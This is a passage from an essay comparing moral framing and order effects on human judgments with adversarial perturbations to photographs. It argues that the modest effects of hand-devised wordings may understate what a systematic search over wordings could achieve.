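Percentages from these experiments can't be compared directly with those from the picture experiments. Choosing between two disease programmes, rating a push on a seven-point scale and picking the more cat-like omelette differ in difficulty and in how much the facts favour either answer. The kind of influence each change has can still be compared.

Gain and loss wording resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion more than it resembles a perturbed photograph. With both the wording and the illusion, the designer chooses the direction of the error, and knowing about the effect doesn't prevent it. But the wording sways people much less if they have just answered the same question in the other wording, while the illusion's two lines still look unequal side by side.

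Researchers computed the perturbations to photographs and could target almost any category. Moral psychologists have only a handful of changes that shift moral verdicts, and each affects a limited set of verdicts in a limited way. But nobody has run a comparable search over wordings, and perturbed pictures also had little effect on people until researchers had better models for designing them. The modest average effect of wordings devised by hand is therefore a poor guide to what a search might find.

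The strongest moral effects mostly occur in cases where the considerations are nearly balanced. The two disease programmes have the same expected number of deaths, just as neither omelette was really more like a cat. Where most people have a firm view, as with pushing the man, changing the order does little. None of these experiments got most people to reverse their verdict on a case where nearly everyone agrees while keeping the facts and the question the same. Hall and colleagues did get people to argue against views they had just expressed strongly, but only by misleading them about what those views were.
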